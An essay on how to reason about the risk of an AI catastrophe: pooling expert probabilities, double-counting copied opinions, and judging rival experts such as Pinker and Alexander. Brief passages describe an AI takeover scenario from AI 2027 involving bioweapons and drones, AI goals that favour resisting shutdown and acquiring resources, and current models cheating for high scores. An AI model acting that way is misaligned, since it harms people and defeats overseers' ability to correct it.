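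One ordinary person has a tiny probability of making the difference. Suppose a million people campaign for a halt, and together they make it one percentage point more likely. In the illustrative case, a halt lowers the risk by 9.4 points, so the campaign lowers it by 0.094 points. Each campaigner's equal share is a reduction of about one in a billion. Every campaigner should ignore a probability this small under Buffon's rule, but not under Monton's.

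Yudkowsky addressed this in the same 2013 post. Each extra dollar inevitably adds only a small chance of success to a large project that either succeeds or fails, but he didn't think that made the project a case of Pascal's wager. He thought it would be one only if the project as a whole had a tiny chance of success and its supporters used the size of the potential benefit to end the discussion.

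He seems right about this, because small contributions to a campaign add up. If a million people each ignored a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk, together they would ignore a reduction of about one in a thousand. By contrast, if a million people each paid a mugger, the chance that any of the threats was real would probably still be minute. Voting is like campaigning in this respect. One vote hardly ever decides a national election, but that doesn't make elections unimportant or voting fanatical.

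Someone campaigning for a halt to AI development can make the case by counting only people alive now. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion of them, lowering its probability by one in a billion saves about eight lives on average, before subtracting any losses from the halt. By contrast, someone who says that even a one-in-10³⁰ chance of saving humanity is worth any sacrifice, because 10⁵⁰ people might live in the future, relies on fanaticism.

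The one-in-a-billion estimate could still be badly wrong. Nobody can measure an effect this small, and even its direction is uncertain, because a clumsy campaign could provoke a backlash or lead to one of the harmful pauses on Bostrom's list. Donors and campaigners should therefore look mainly at whether the whole project is likely to help, and only then at their share of it.

Yudkowsky's later despair is hard to reconcile with his own standard. In April 2022 he wrote that the chance of survival rounds to zero. If so, any project that depended on survival might have only a tiny chance of success. He asked people to keep working for the sake of dignity, a reason that doesn't depend on how much success would be worth. People who think a halt has a few percent chance of happening, and would greatly lower the risk if it did, don't need to appeal to dignity.

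## How to combine an expert's probability with one's own

How much precaution makes sense depends partly on how likely a person thinks the pessimists' account is. Someone who can't check that account has to rely at least partly on what other people believe, and specialists disagree enormously. If one puts the risk at 95% and another at 1%, "follow the experts" is too vague to act on.

### Adopting one expert's credence

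The simplest way to defer to an expert about a claim A is to have credences that satisfy, for every value x,

P(A, given that the expert's credence in A is x) = x.

Philosophers call a source an expert function for you if you adopt its probabilities as your own. If you treat a forecaster this way and she gives rain a 70% chance, you become 70% confident of rain.

Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, work out when it is reasonable to adopt an expert's probability as your own. They count someone as an expert for you if she shares your world-view but knows more. You and she once had the same information and gave the same probability to everything, and since then she has learned something that you haven't. Her new probability is the one you would have if you had learned it too, so you should adopt it even if you never find out what she learned.

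Few real experts fit this description. If you know something that the expert doesn't, Dawid and colleagues recommend treating yourself as another expert and combining the two opinions. They also think it would be rash to take an opinion at face value from someone whose world-view conflicts with yours. This is a serious problem in the debate about AI, because Yudkowsky and a sceptic can read the same experiment and still disagree about what a superintelligence would do. Yudkowsky's credence depends on his general picture of minds as well as on his knowledge, so a sceptic can't adopt that credence for the sake of the knowledge without also accepting the picture.

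### Why nobody can fully defer to two experts

Suppose you want to defer fully to two weather forecasters, Al and Bert. If you hear only one forecast, you adopt it. If you hear both and they differ, you take a weighted average. Gallow proves in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* that your credences can't work this way unless you are certain that Al and Bert will always agree. Dawid and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion about averaging in 1995.

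The proof is short. Let a be Al's forecast and b Bert's, and let α be the weight you give Al when you hear both. If you have heard only Al, your credence in rain should be a. But it should also equal the average of the credences you might have after hearing Bert as well, so

a = αa + (1 − α) × (the b you expect, given a).

This is true only if the value you expect for b, given a, is a. By the same reasoning, the value you expect for a, given b, must be b. So the average of a × b equals both the average of a² and the average of b². Since (a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b², the average of (a − b)² must be zero. A square is never negative, so its average can be zero only if a and b are always equal.

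An example from Dawid and colleagues suggests what is wrong with averaging. An insurer knows that 11% of 42-year-olds and 18% of travelling salesmen have a motor accident each year, and wants to know the risk for a 42-year-old travelling salesman. The average of the two figures is 14.5%. But if only 8% of all drivers have an accident, his age and his job are both associated with above-average risk, and his own risk might well be above 18%. Similarly, if two forecasters with separate evidence both say 90%, you may have good reason to be more than 90% confident.

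Gallow suggests either deferring to neither forecaster individually and using their forecasts only in combination, or ranking them and letting one overrule the other. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extend his result to a larger class of rules and consider trusting each expert imperfectly. All these solutions require some view about how the experts are related, so knowing that each is excellent isn't enough.

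### Trusting an expert without copying her

Full deference can be a mistake even with a single expert, if she isn't sure that her own opinions deserve it. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls such experts "modest". In one of its examples, you think two possibilities are equally likely. The expert will give the first a 90% chance if it is true, and the second an 80% chance if that one is true. If you learn that she gives the first possibility 90%, you can be certain that it is true, so you shouldn't copy her 90%. But she is closer to the truth than you are in both cases, so you would do better to let her make your decisions.

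Dorst and colleagues define deferring to an expert as preferring, for any decision, to use her probabilities rather than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust: for any quantity, if you learn that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t too. Deferring to her also amounts to expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours on any reasonable measure.

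A LessWrong post, *Local trust*, applies the idea to a single question and shows that you can trust somebody in this sense even if she is sometimes overconfident. Suppose Alice is equally likely to give rain 10%, 75% or 90%, and you think the true chances in these cases are 5%, 70% and 98%. Somebody offers you a ticket for 72 cents that pays $1 if it rains. Without Alice, you would put the chance of rain at about 58% and refuse. If she decides for you, she buys the ticket when she says 75% or 90%, and you gain eight cents on average, because the expected gain when she says 90% is larger than the small expected loss when she says 75%.

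This comparison assumes that you hand over the decision before hearing Alice's forecast. If you could hear it first, you would refuse the ticket at 75% and do a little better. A government choosing its scientific advisers hands over the decision before hearing their forecasts. A reader who already knows that Soares puts the probability of catastrophe above 50% can discount his estimate if there is a good reason to think it too high.

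### Whether an authority replaces one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a stronger kind of deference in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that when you recognise someone as an authority on a question, the fact that the authority believes something replaces your own reasons for and against it. On the rival view, often called the total evidence view, the authority's belief is one more piece of evidence to weigh alongside those reasons, though perhaps a very strong one.

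Zagzebski's case rests on reliability. Suppose an authority answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, you answer 70% correctly, and your mistakes are independent of hers. When you disagree, she is right about 79% of the time. If you sometimes side with yourself because your own reasons seem strong, you will usually do worse than if you always followed her. You could do better only if you could identify her mistakes, and if you could do that reliably, you would have little need for an authority.

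Jennifer Lackey objects that Zagzebski's view leaves people defenceless when an authority says something outrageous. If a normally reliable doctor prescribes a hundred times the usual dose, a patient who has set aside all her own reasons has no basis for questioning it. A defender of Zagzebski can answer that the prescription shows that the doctor isn't an authority. But the patient can conclude this only by using her own beliefs about doses, which she was supposed to have set aside.

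Lackey also thinks that treating experts as authorities makes widespread disagreement among them intractable. If two authorities contradict each other, they can't both replace your reasons, and you can't use reasons you have given up to choose between them. She prefers to treat experts as advisers whose guidance you weigh. Others, including Christoph Jäger, worry that replacing your reasons does nothing for your understanding, which a good teacher should improve.

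The definition used by Dawid and colleagues settles part of this dispute. If the expert already knows everything you know and has weighed it properly, adding your reasons to her conclusion counts them twice, but you should still use any separate information you have. For example, the pessimists probably considered long ago whether people could simply unplug a dangerous AI, so a newcomer who raises this objection shouldn't lower the pessimists' probability much because of it. A diplomat who knows how governments negotiate over weapons, however, may have evidence the pessimists lack about a treaty.

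### One expert at 95% and another at 1%

Suppose one expert gives catastrophe a 95% chance if somebody builds superintelligence soon, and another gives it 1% on the same condition. Either of them could be you. Their odds of catastrophe are 19:1 and 1:99. Pooling means turning several people's probabilities into one, and the common rules give very different answers:

| Rule | Calculation | Pooled probability |
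|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the probabilities | (95% + 1%) / 2 | 48% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | √(19 × 1/99) = 0.44 | 30% |
| Independent evidence, starting from 50% | 19 × 1/99 = 0.19 | 16% |
| Independent evidence, starting from 10% | 19 × 1/99 × 9 = 1.73 | 63% |

The last three calculations give odds, which still have to be converted into a probability.

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks that one of the two accounts is right but has no idea which, because it gives each a credence of 50%. The optimist's degree of confidence has little effect on the result, since the mean would still be 47.5% if the optimist's figure were one in a million.

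The arithmetic mean can also mislead when new evidence arrives. Suppose both experts agree that some finding is ten times as likely if there won't be a catastrophe. The finding lowers their estimates to about 66% and 0.1%, which average 33%. But someone who averaged the original estimates first, getting 48%, and then applied the same evidence would end up at about 8%. The results differ because the finding is also evidence about the experts. The optimist thought it much more likely than the pessimist did, so the optimist should now get about 87% of the weight instead of half. Gallow notes that averaging and learning generally conflict like this if the weights stay fixed.

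The geometric mean of the odds avoids the conflict because it gives about 4% after the finding, whether people pool the estimates before or after they hear about it. The rule is reasonable if both experts are interpreting the same evidence and their errors are about equally likely to push the log odds up or down. However, it gives too much influence to anyone who claims to be nearly certain. If the optimist said one in a million, the pooled probability would drop from 30% to 0.4%, and if the optimist said zero, it would be zero whatever anyone else believed. An overconfident pessimist can similarly push it up.

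The rule for independent evidence assumes that both experts started from the same probability and then learned different things, and that once we know whether a catastrophe will happen, one expert's evidence tells us nothing further about the other's. If L₁ and L₂ are their log odds and L₀ is the log odds of the shared starting point, the pooled log odds are

L₁ + L₂ − L₀.

Each expert's estimate already includes the starting point, so adding them counts it twice, and the formula subtracts it once.

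A lower starting point gives a higher answer because the experts' final estimates stay the same, so the starting point determines how much each must have learned. From 50%, the pessimist's evidence multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 19, while the optimist's divides them by 99. From 10%, the pessimist's evidence multiplies the odds by 171, while the optimist's divides them by only 11. If they had started at 1%, the optimist would have learned nothing and the answer would be the pessimist's 95%. Nobody can say what probability of an AI catastrophe these two people should have started from, so anyone who uses this rule has to defend a number that neither of them stated.

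Their evidence will also overlap. Dawid and colleagues work through a model that allows for this. If both experts have equally strong evidence, and c is the correlation between the two bodies of evidence once we know the outcome, the pooled log odds are

[L₁ + L₂ − (1 − c)L₀] / (1 + c).

| Correlation c | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 41% |
| close to 1 | 30% | 30% |

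As the overlap grows, the starting point matters less and the answer approaches the geometric mean. But two experts with almost the same evidence would rarely end up at 95% and 1%. A gap that wide suggests that they had different starting points or reason differently, and no formula for merging their evidence can show which of them reasons better.

### Counting the same opinion twice

Suppose a second pessimist also says 95%. If her evidence is independent of the first pessimist's, and they both started at 50%, the two together justify odds of 361:1, or 99.7%. If she read the first one's book and believed it, the answer is still 95%. Copying also distorts simple averages. Five pessimists at 95% and one optimist at 1% average 79%, but if four of the pessimists copied the fifth, the five should count as one, which gives the original 48%.

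*Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) shows that a group of experts whose judgments depend on one another provides no more information than an equal or smaller number of independent experts. For example, if ten experts make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.8, their average is only as accurate as the average of about 1.2 independent experts.

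People who write about AI risk have mostly read each other's work, and many of them are friends or colleagues. Yudkowsky and Soares have worked at the same institute for years and wrote their book together, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had discovered the danger separately. The optimists may also be copying each other. Still, someone who studied an argument carefully and could have rejected it adds more evidence than someone who only repeats it.

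### Hinton's two numbers

Double counting would be easier to avoid if people said how much of their estimate came from others. An independent impression is what a person would believe based only on their own reasoning, while an all-things-considered view also takes into account what others believe.

Geoffrey Hinton has given both his own estimate and one that accounts for other people's opinions. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as saying in 2024 that he personally thought the existential risk was "more than 50 percent". In the same answer, he said he didn't usually say this because other people thought the risk was lower, and that a plausible figure, taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, was about 10 to 20%.

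The public has usually heard the lower range. TechSpot quotes Hinton giving a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will take over, which he calls "just a wild guess". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports the same range as his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, without mentioning his higher impression. *If Anyone Builds It* leaves out the lower range. A reader of either the Axios article or the book could easily misjudge how worried he is, or how much he has allowed for disagreement.

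To allow for other people's opinions, you also have to know what they are. Earlier in the same video, Hinton put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%. *If Anyone Builds It* denies that this is Yudkowsky's view and calls such confidence insane. Someone who defers to Yudkowsky in the belief that he is a fatalist is making a similar mistake.

Suppose that five researchers have independent impressions of 55%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 5%, which average 15%. If the first defers to the average and reports 15%, while the others report their own impressions, an outsider who averages the reports gets 7%. The outsider has counted the other four twice, once directly and once through the first researcher's answer. If all five report their all-things-considered views, the outsider sees five reports of 15%, which look as though the researchers reached them separately. Nobody can tell from these reports that one researcher's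 own impression is 55%, or ask why.

Groups therefore need their members to report both their independent impressions and their all-things-considered views. Independent impressions are better for pooling and for finding out where people disagree. All-things-considered views are usually better for deciding what to do, because they use more information. If a survey just asks for "your probability", it may collect a mixture of the two.

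People may find it hard to keep their own probability separate from an expert's, especially after years of working with the same colleagues. But they can at least admit when they are relying on someone else. *Tools for deferring gracefully* ranks original work as most respectable, open deference as respectable enough, and deferring while pretending not to as least respectable.

People should also pool conditional probabilities separately for each condition. *If Anyone Builds It* calls it defeatist to give one probability instead of several, each assuming a different response from society. Ruth puts the risk at 90% if someone builds superintelligence and 5% if nobody does, while Owen puts it at 20% either way. Someone who trusts them equally and averages their estimates gets 55% if someone builds it and 12.5% if nobody does, and so should expect holding off to lower the risk by 42.5 points.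 Taking the geometric mean of their odds instead gives 60% and about 10%, a difference of about 50 points.

### How modest to be

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Gregory Lewis, 2017) argues that people should usually give hardly any weight to the view they personally find most persuasive, and should instead follow an idealised consensus of the relevant experts. The main appeal of this approach is symmetry. If two people have equally reliable thermometers that show different temperatures, neither has any reason to favour a reading just because it came from their own thermometer. Lewis thinks the same is true of judgements, and that experts' judgements are usually more reliable than our own.

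Lewis recommends that someone who thinks they see a flaw in an expert's reasoning become less confident that the flaw is real, rather than conclude that the expert is less reliable than they thought. His example is a crank who believes that there are no more real numbers than whole numbers. The crank's own beliefs give him excellent reasons to think that mathematicians are incompetent. People can examine arguments as well as count opinions, but a general policy of trusting people less whenever they disagree with you will mislead most of those who adopt it.

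Such demotion happens in the AI debate. In 2023, for example, Kokotajlo said that AI doom was 70% likely and that people who put it below about 20% were being very unreasonable. He may have had other reasons to doubt their judgement, but if his only reason was that they disagreed with him, Lewis's argument applies.

Yudkowsky takes the opposite side in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), arguing that amateurs can sometimes beat experts. Almost nobody can predict tomorrow's share prices better than the market, because anyone who could would make money by trading, and those trades would correct the prices. But many institutions have no such mechanism. Yudkowsky had thought the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was far too tight, and believes he was proved right when the bank loosened it and the economy improved. The central bankers had little to gain from getting it right, and an outsider who knew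 better had no way to profit by correcting them.

He also denies that cranks' inability to recognise a good argument proves that nobody can recognise one. Dreamers often can't tell that they're dreaming, but it doesn't follow that people who are awake can't tell that they're awake. He thinks people should look at the details of each case, test their judgement where they can, and update quickly when they turn out to be wrong.

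Yudkowsky's Bank of Japan example is weaker evidence against deference than it first appears. He agreed with some professional economists against others, so he was choosing between experts, not overruling all of them. He also picked the example himself, and one success doesn't show how often such choices go well. But his point about incentives is relevant to AI, because researchers at AI companies may lose money and status if they conclude that nobody should build superintelligence. That is a reason to discount their reassurance. People who warn about AI for a living have incentives too, so this doesn't automatically favour the pessimists.

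Lewis's rule is also hard to apply when the experts have no consensus. It would probably produce an estimate between the extremes. Someone who considers the risk negligible would have to raise their estimate, perhaps to around 10%, the median in AI Impacts' survey, while a confident pessimist would have to lower theirs, as Hinton did. So people who dismiss the danger because the pessimists' argument seems odd to them can't justify doing so by appealing to modesty.

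If everyone deferred to others and nobody formed an independent view, there would soon be no expert opinion worth following. But researchers can pursue an unpopular idea without being sure that it is right. An alignment researcher whose own estimate of the risk is 80% could base her work on the reasoning behind that estimate, and still use a lower one, adjusted for other experts' views, when she advises a government or decides whether to save for retirement.

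## How to judge experts whose reasoning one cannot follow

Any rule for combining experts' probabilities requires some judgment of how reliable each expert is. The journalist Singal points out in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that some smart people take seriously the claim that AI might kill everyone, while others call it hysterical nonsense. The average reader therefore can't settle the matter by asking who is smart.

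In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks whether a novice can have good reason to trust one of two rival experts without first becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the arguments the rivals give against each other, the agreement of other experts, third parties' opinions of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these, but that novices can only occasionally get them. The other four are easier to get in the dispute about AI, though some of them help very little.

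### What an outsider can learn from an argument

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't check it and exoteric if a novice can. Many of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, so a novice can rarely accept the conclusion from the argument alone. But the novice may still learn something from how two experts debate. If one rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never rebuts hers, she probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters can produce them too. It can also take some expertise to tell a real rebuttal from a change of subject.

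A written dispute gives outsiders more time to check claims than a live debate does. In September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI doom, which Pinker had expressed scepticism about in a 2018 book. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, writing that formal debates reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth and admitted that he had mainly wanted to watch Pinker squirm. They argued in writing instead.

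Pinker argues that pessimists treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3, however hard intelligence is to define. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores. He also cited a paper's joke argument that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

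Much of this can be checked without expertise. Anyone can see that newer models beat older ones at a very wide range of tasks, so the variety of mental abilities is a poor reason to expect AI to stay below human level. But the cruise ship doesn't address Pinker's point that a brilliant system might still need months of laboratory experiments to develop a weapon. It also doesn't address his objection that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, which a Chinese news report describes (IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*). A reader could reasonably accept Alexander's point about rising ability and leave the other two questions open.

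Pinker (2026) returned to the subject that November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, the forecast Alexander wrote with Kokotajlo and others. In the passage, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons and then hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker's heading is "Really? Really?", the question Alexander had wanted to ask Pinker on stage after each sentence of Pinker's own writing. The passage sounds far-fetched, but any story this detailed is unlikely, because every detail has to come true. The general danger could still be real even if the detail about drones is wrong. By the same reasoning, pessimists shouldn't expect a vivid story to persuade anyone, since vividness makes a story more gripping but not more probable.

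Pinker also says that Alexander's estimate of the chance of human extinction, between one in five and one in three, is higher than Marco Rubio's chance of winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the nomination has a date and, as Pinker acknowledges, Alexander's estimate doesn't. Pinker then says that 2027, the year the forecasters had considered most likely, was about six weeks away. The passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030, but a hasty reader might think the forecasters had expected extinction in 2027. A novice can catch both problems without knowing any computer science. They are little help in judging whether AI is dangerous, but they help in judging how carefully Pinker has represented the people he is assessing.

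In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, an episode of Michael Shermer's podcast, Shermer (2026) and Pinker discussed where precise-sounding estimates of extinction come from. The question is a good one, and Christiano has admitted that he knows of no quantitative model behind these estimates. But the lack of data also makes it hard to defend a confident estimate near zero.

Each side also accuses the other of ignoring the relevant specialists. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that discussions of the existential threat are "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and the history of technology, and that they pile one dubious assumption on another. *A detailed critique of one section*, an older response to his chapter on existential threats, says that he ignored the scholarly literature and relied on popular articles,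 one of which the critic wrote. Goldman would take this criticism to mean that Pinker lacks even "weak" expertise, which is knowing the evidence and what other researchers make of it, whether or not one's own conclusions are right. Readers can test such a charge by checking the footnotes.

### Who agrees, and how they came to agree

A novice could find eminent people on either side. In Lehmann's (2026) interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Kaplan rejects the pessimists' case. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, thinks humanity may lose control of a superintelligence, and that Hinton thinks Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

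Goldman shows why counting such names can mislead. Suppose one expert, X, already believes a claim. The agreement of a second expert, Y, multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is false).

If Y blindly follows a guru, X, the probability that Y agrees with X is 1 whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time but would agree just as often when X was wrong. The value of Y's agreement depends on whether he would have noticed a mistake that X missed.

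Selection also makes expert head counts harder to interpret. For example, 1,000 students might read the case for AI doom and 50 might find it convincing. If 40 of those 50 become alignment researchers, and only ten of the other 950 do, a survey of alignment researchers will show 80% support for a case that did not convince 95% of its readers, mostly because of who chose to join the field. People who think building powerful AI will kill everyone are also less likely to take a job building it, so selection partly explains the optimism among AI developers too.

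A field can be right even if it mostly attracts people who already agree with it. Most evolutionary biologists accepted evolution before they entered the field, and they are right about it. To judge the pessimists' case by its supporters, an outsider would need to know what share of the people who studied it carefully came to accept it. That count would have to include those who were unconvinced and left for other work, and nobody seems to keep such a record.

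Opinions also spread after people join a field. A newcomer whose colleagues and friends all worry about AI may suffer socially for disagreeing with them. People who work full-time on a danger are also likely to find more arguments that it is real than casual critics find against it. This matters less over many years, because the strongest arguments on each side tend to come out early, and newcomers can then examine them.

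Sceptics influence each other in the same way. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, says that before he looked into the issue he already knew two of the smartest "anti-doomers" alive, Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson, and that talking to them shifted his views quite a bit. He might have reached a different view if he had known Soares instead. Because he discloses this, a reader can avoid counting him as a third independent sceptic.

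Degrees, prizes and professional posts reflect third parties' opinions of an expert, and they add a little evidence. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because they show that established experts think the holder has mastered the field's basic facts and methods. Hinton's Nobel Prize is strong evidence that he understands neural networks. But no established body of experts has mastered the behaviour of superintelligences, so nobody can award a credential in it.

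Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, is more sceptical about experts in general. He cites evidence that they have much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance. This can't be so for every kind of question. Goldman points out that rocket scientists had to find a series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the Moon among the indefinitely many that wouldn't, which they could hardly have done by luck. But they could test their rockets along the way. People forecasting superintelligence get much less feedback, so Mizrahi's doubts apply more strongly to them.

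### Interests on both sides

Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias needn't explain the whole gap, because companies may have sponsored studies of more promising drugs. Still, a company's good news about its own drug is weak evidence, because the company would probably have reported good news anyway. An AI company's assurance that its product is safe is similarly weak evidence.

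By this reasoning, a warning from inside an AI company should carry extra weight unless it also serves the company. Townhall's *An AI Researcher Predicts a Jobless Future and Total Welfare Dependence* (2026) argues that it does, because AI attracts more attention the more powerful and world-changing it sounds, and because government restrictions could hurt smaller competitors more than the companies that ask for them. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports a similar worry from a conference in Vienna.

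The charge fits some warnings better than others. Wang's announcement that superintelligence is arriving advertises his industry's power, even though he also wants the industry to change course. The charge fits Townhall's own example poorly. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, said that people "should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI", and that AI research should slow to a quarter of its present pace. Those statements seem unlikely to attract customers. The charge doesn't fit MIRI at all, because it sells no AI and wants a treaty that would stop companies from building more powerful systems.

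But MIRI has its own interests. A nonprofit that warns about AI needs donors who fear AI, and someone who has spent twenty years on a danger would find it painful to conclude that the danger was small. Townhall also asks why developers of open-source AI seem less worried. These developers may have noticed something the big companies missed, but they would also be among the first to suffer from strict limits on who can release a model.

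Other researchers have a reason to sound calmer than they feel. The claim that machines will kill everyone sounds like science fiction, and a scientist who repeats it risks looking foolish. Pinker calls most doom scenarios "preposterous". A young researcher who privately put the risk at 30% might well keep quiet after hearing an eminent professor say that.

Goldman worries most about a bias that affects a whole field, because a novice can't correct for it by asking more of the field's members. AI developers, safety nonprofits and academic sceptics may each have a bias of this kind. Knowing this helps readers decide whose statements to discount, but they can't work out the probability of catastrophe from it.

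### A skill that outsiders can't see

Yudkowsky says so few experts share his confidence because seeing the problem takes a rare ability. In MIRI's dialogue about trading drones, Coral, the security expert, calls a similar ability "security mindset". She complains that the start-up's boss imagines his system working as he intends instead of imagining how it might fail. She thinks neither general intelligence nor programming talent guarantees the ability, because if they did, the internet would be far more secure.

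Coral thinks people with security mindset can notice when others lack it, but people without it struggle to tell who has it. She compares this to the investor Paul Graham's point about taste in design. A boss with no taste who wanted to hire another Steve Jobs would end up with a man in a suit who was good at pretending to be him. She tells Amber, the investor, that Amber may have too little of the skill to recognise an executive who has much more of it.

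Yudkowsky applies a similar idea to his own field in the closing points of *AGI Ruin*. He writes that he noticed the deadly difficulties without anyone arguing him into it, and that he doesn't know how to train this ability in others. In his view, agreeing with his list doesn't make a reader his peer, because a peer could have written it unprompted. He also doubts that geniuses from other fields would be much help, since they proved themselves on problems where people can quickly tell good results from bad ones.

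The same issue came up in a 2021 online discussion between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky thought he understood how minds pursue goals deeply enough to reject hopeful plans for alignment, much as a physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without finding the faulty part. Ngo wanted to know what successful predictions this understanding had produced in advance, as one would expect of a deep scientific theory. Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo would need to do exercises to grasp the idea as he did, but Yudkowsky didn't know how to set them.

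Whether Yudkowsky has a rare insight or is simply overconfident, most experts will disagree with him, his explanations will often fail to persuade them, and he will say that they are missing something. Evidence that is equally likely either way should not change a person's credence. His claim to a special skill therefore gives an outsider no reason to believe in doom, and the failure of his explanations is only weak evidence against doom.

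In computer security, outsiders can eventually tell real expertise from apparent expertise, because an expert can break into a system while its owner watches. Nobody could safely give such a demonstration with a superintelligence. Other evidence can still suggest that an expert's skill is real, such as successful predictions, which a novice can check once the date arrives, just as anyone can confirm an eclipse on the day.

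Coral herself suggests another test when she tells Amber to look for someone vouched for by Bruce Schneier, a well-known security specialist. If pessimists really have security mindset, experienced security professionals should be able to recognise it in them, even though most people can't. The best judges would be professionals with no ties to the pessimists, chosen before anyone knew what they thought.

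It matters that somebody picks the specialists before their verdicts are known. Suppose a fair-minded specialist who studies the pessimists' case has a 60% chance of accepting it if it is sound, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Each specialist who accepts it doubles the odds that it is sound, and each who rejects it multiplies the odds by 40/70, or about 0.57. If three out of ten accept it, the odds are multiplied by 2³ × 0.57⁷, or about 0.16, which leaves them at roughly a sixth of what they were. Someone who heard only about the three converts would think the odds had risen eightfold. Famous converts such as Hinton are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, unless one also knows how many of their colleagues looked at the same arguments and were not persuaded.

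Outsiders can also check parts of the argument for themselves. The basic case for worrying about alignment rests on three claims that a reader can follow without special skill. People find it very hard to specify exactly what they want. For almost any goal, some harmful actions would help, such as taking resources or preventing a shutdown. And a system can understand what people want without caring about it. Readers can compare these claims with how current models behave, for instance when models cheat to get a high score.

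Even Coral relies on reasons that Amber can follow. When the boss says that of course nobody will program the drones to give money to strangers, Coral explains that he hasn't considered how the drones might do it anyway. Yudkowsky wrote both sides of the argument, so Coral's success proves nothing about real experts, but her method is a good model for them. Outsiders can examine a pessimist's claim that a plan has a particular flaw, but not a bare claim that the planner lacks the right mindset.

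If outsiders find that the steps they can check are sound, they have some reason to trust the pessimists on the rest. That reason is limited because the steps differ in difficulty. The checkable steps support the claim that alignment is a serious problem much better than the claim that present methods will almost certainly fail, and the pessimists' very high probabilities depend on the second claim.

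### Taking a forecast apart

*Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* argues that knowing a field's literature, or who its experts are, is itself expertise in a very specific domain. A forecast of AI catastrophe covers several domains, and hardly anyone is an expert in all of them. Coral acknowledges that corporate politics is slightly outside her expertise, but she then guesses that nobody can fix the start-up's problem.

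The table breaks down a hypothetical pessimist's forecast for the next 20 years. Each probability assumes the events in the rows above have happened. For simplicity, the table leaves out catastrophes from weaker AI.

| Question | Who might know | Pessimist's answer | Reader's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will developers become able to build superintelligence? | AI researchers and forecasters | 90% | 90% |
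| Will they go ahead, with nobody stopping them? | Diplomats, political scientists, campaigners | 95% | 60% |
| Will it cause an existential catastrophe? | Alignment researchers, with specialists in security and biology | 95% | 95% |
| All three | | 81% | 51% |

This reader accepts everything the pessimist believes about the technology but consults other people about politics, and their estimate of the overall risk falls by 30 percentage points. A reader who adopted the 81% would be deferring to an alignment researcher about what governments will do, and there is some evidence that this would be a mistake. Yudkowsky was surprised when people listened to him in 2023, and even a perfect understanding of AI wouldn't have let him predict their reaction.

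The last question in the table could be divided further. Alignment researchers may know best whether a superintelligence would turn against people. Whether it could then defeat them depends partly on computer networks, weapons and diseases, which other specialists understand better. But those specialists would have to take the superintelligence seriously. A biologist who knows how long people take to develop a pathogen may not know how much faster an AI could do it.

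Which parts of an expert's view to use also depends on the decision. A pessimist's doubts about politics are irrelevant to whether a halt to AI development would be worth having. They matter to someone deciding whether to campaign for a halt, but that person should ask people who know about campaigns instead.

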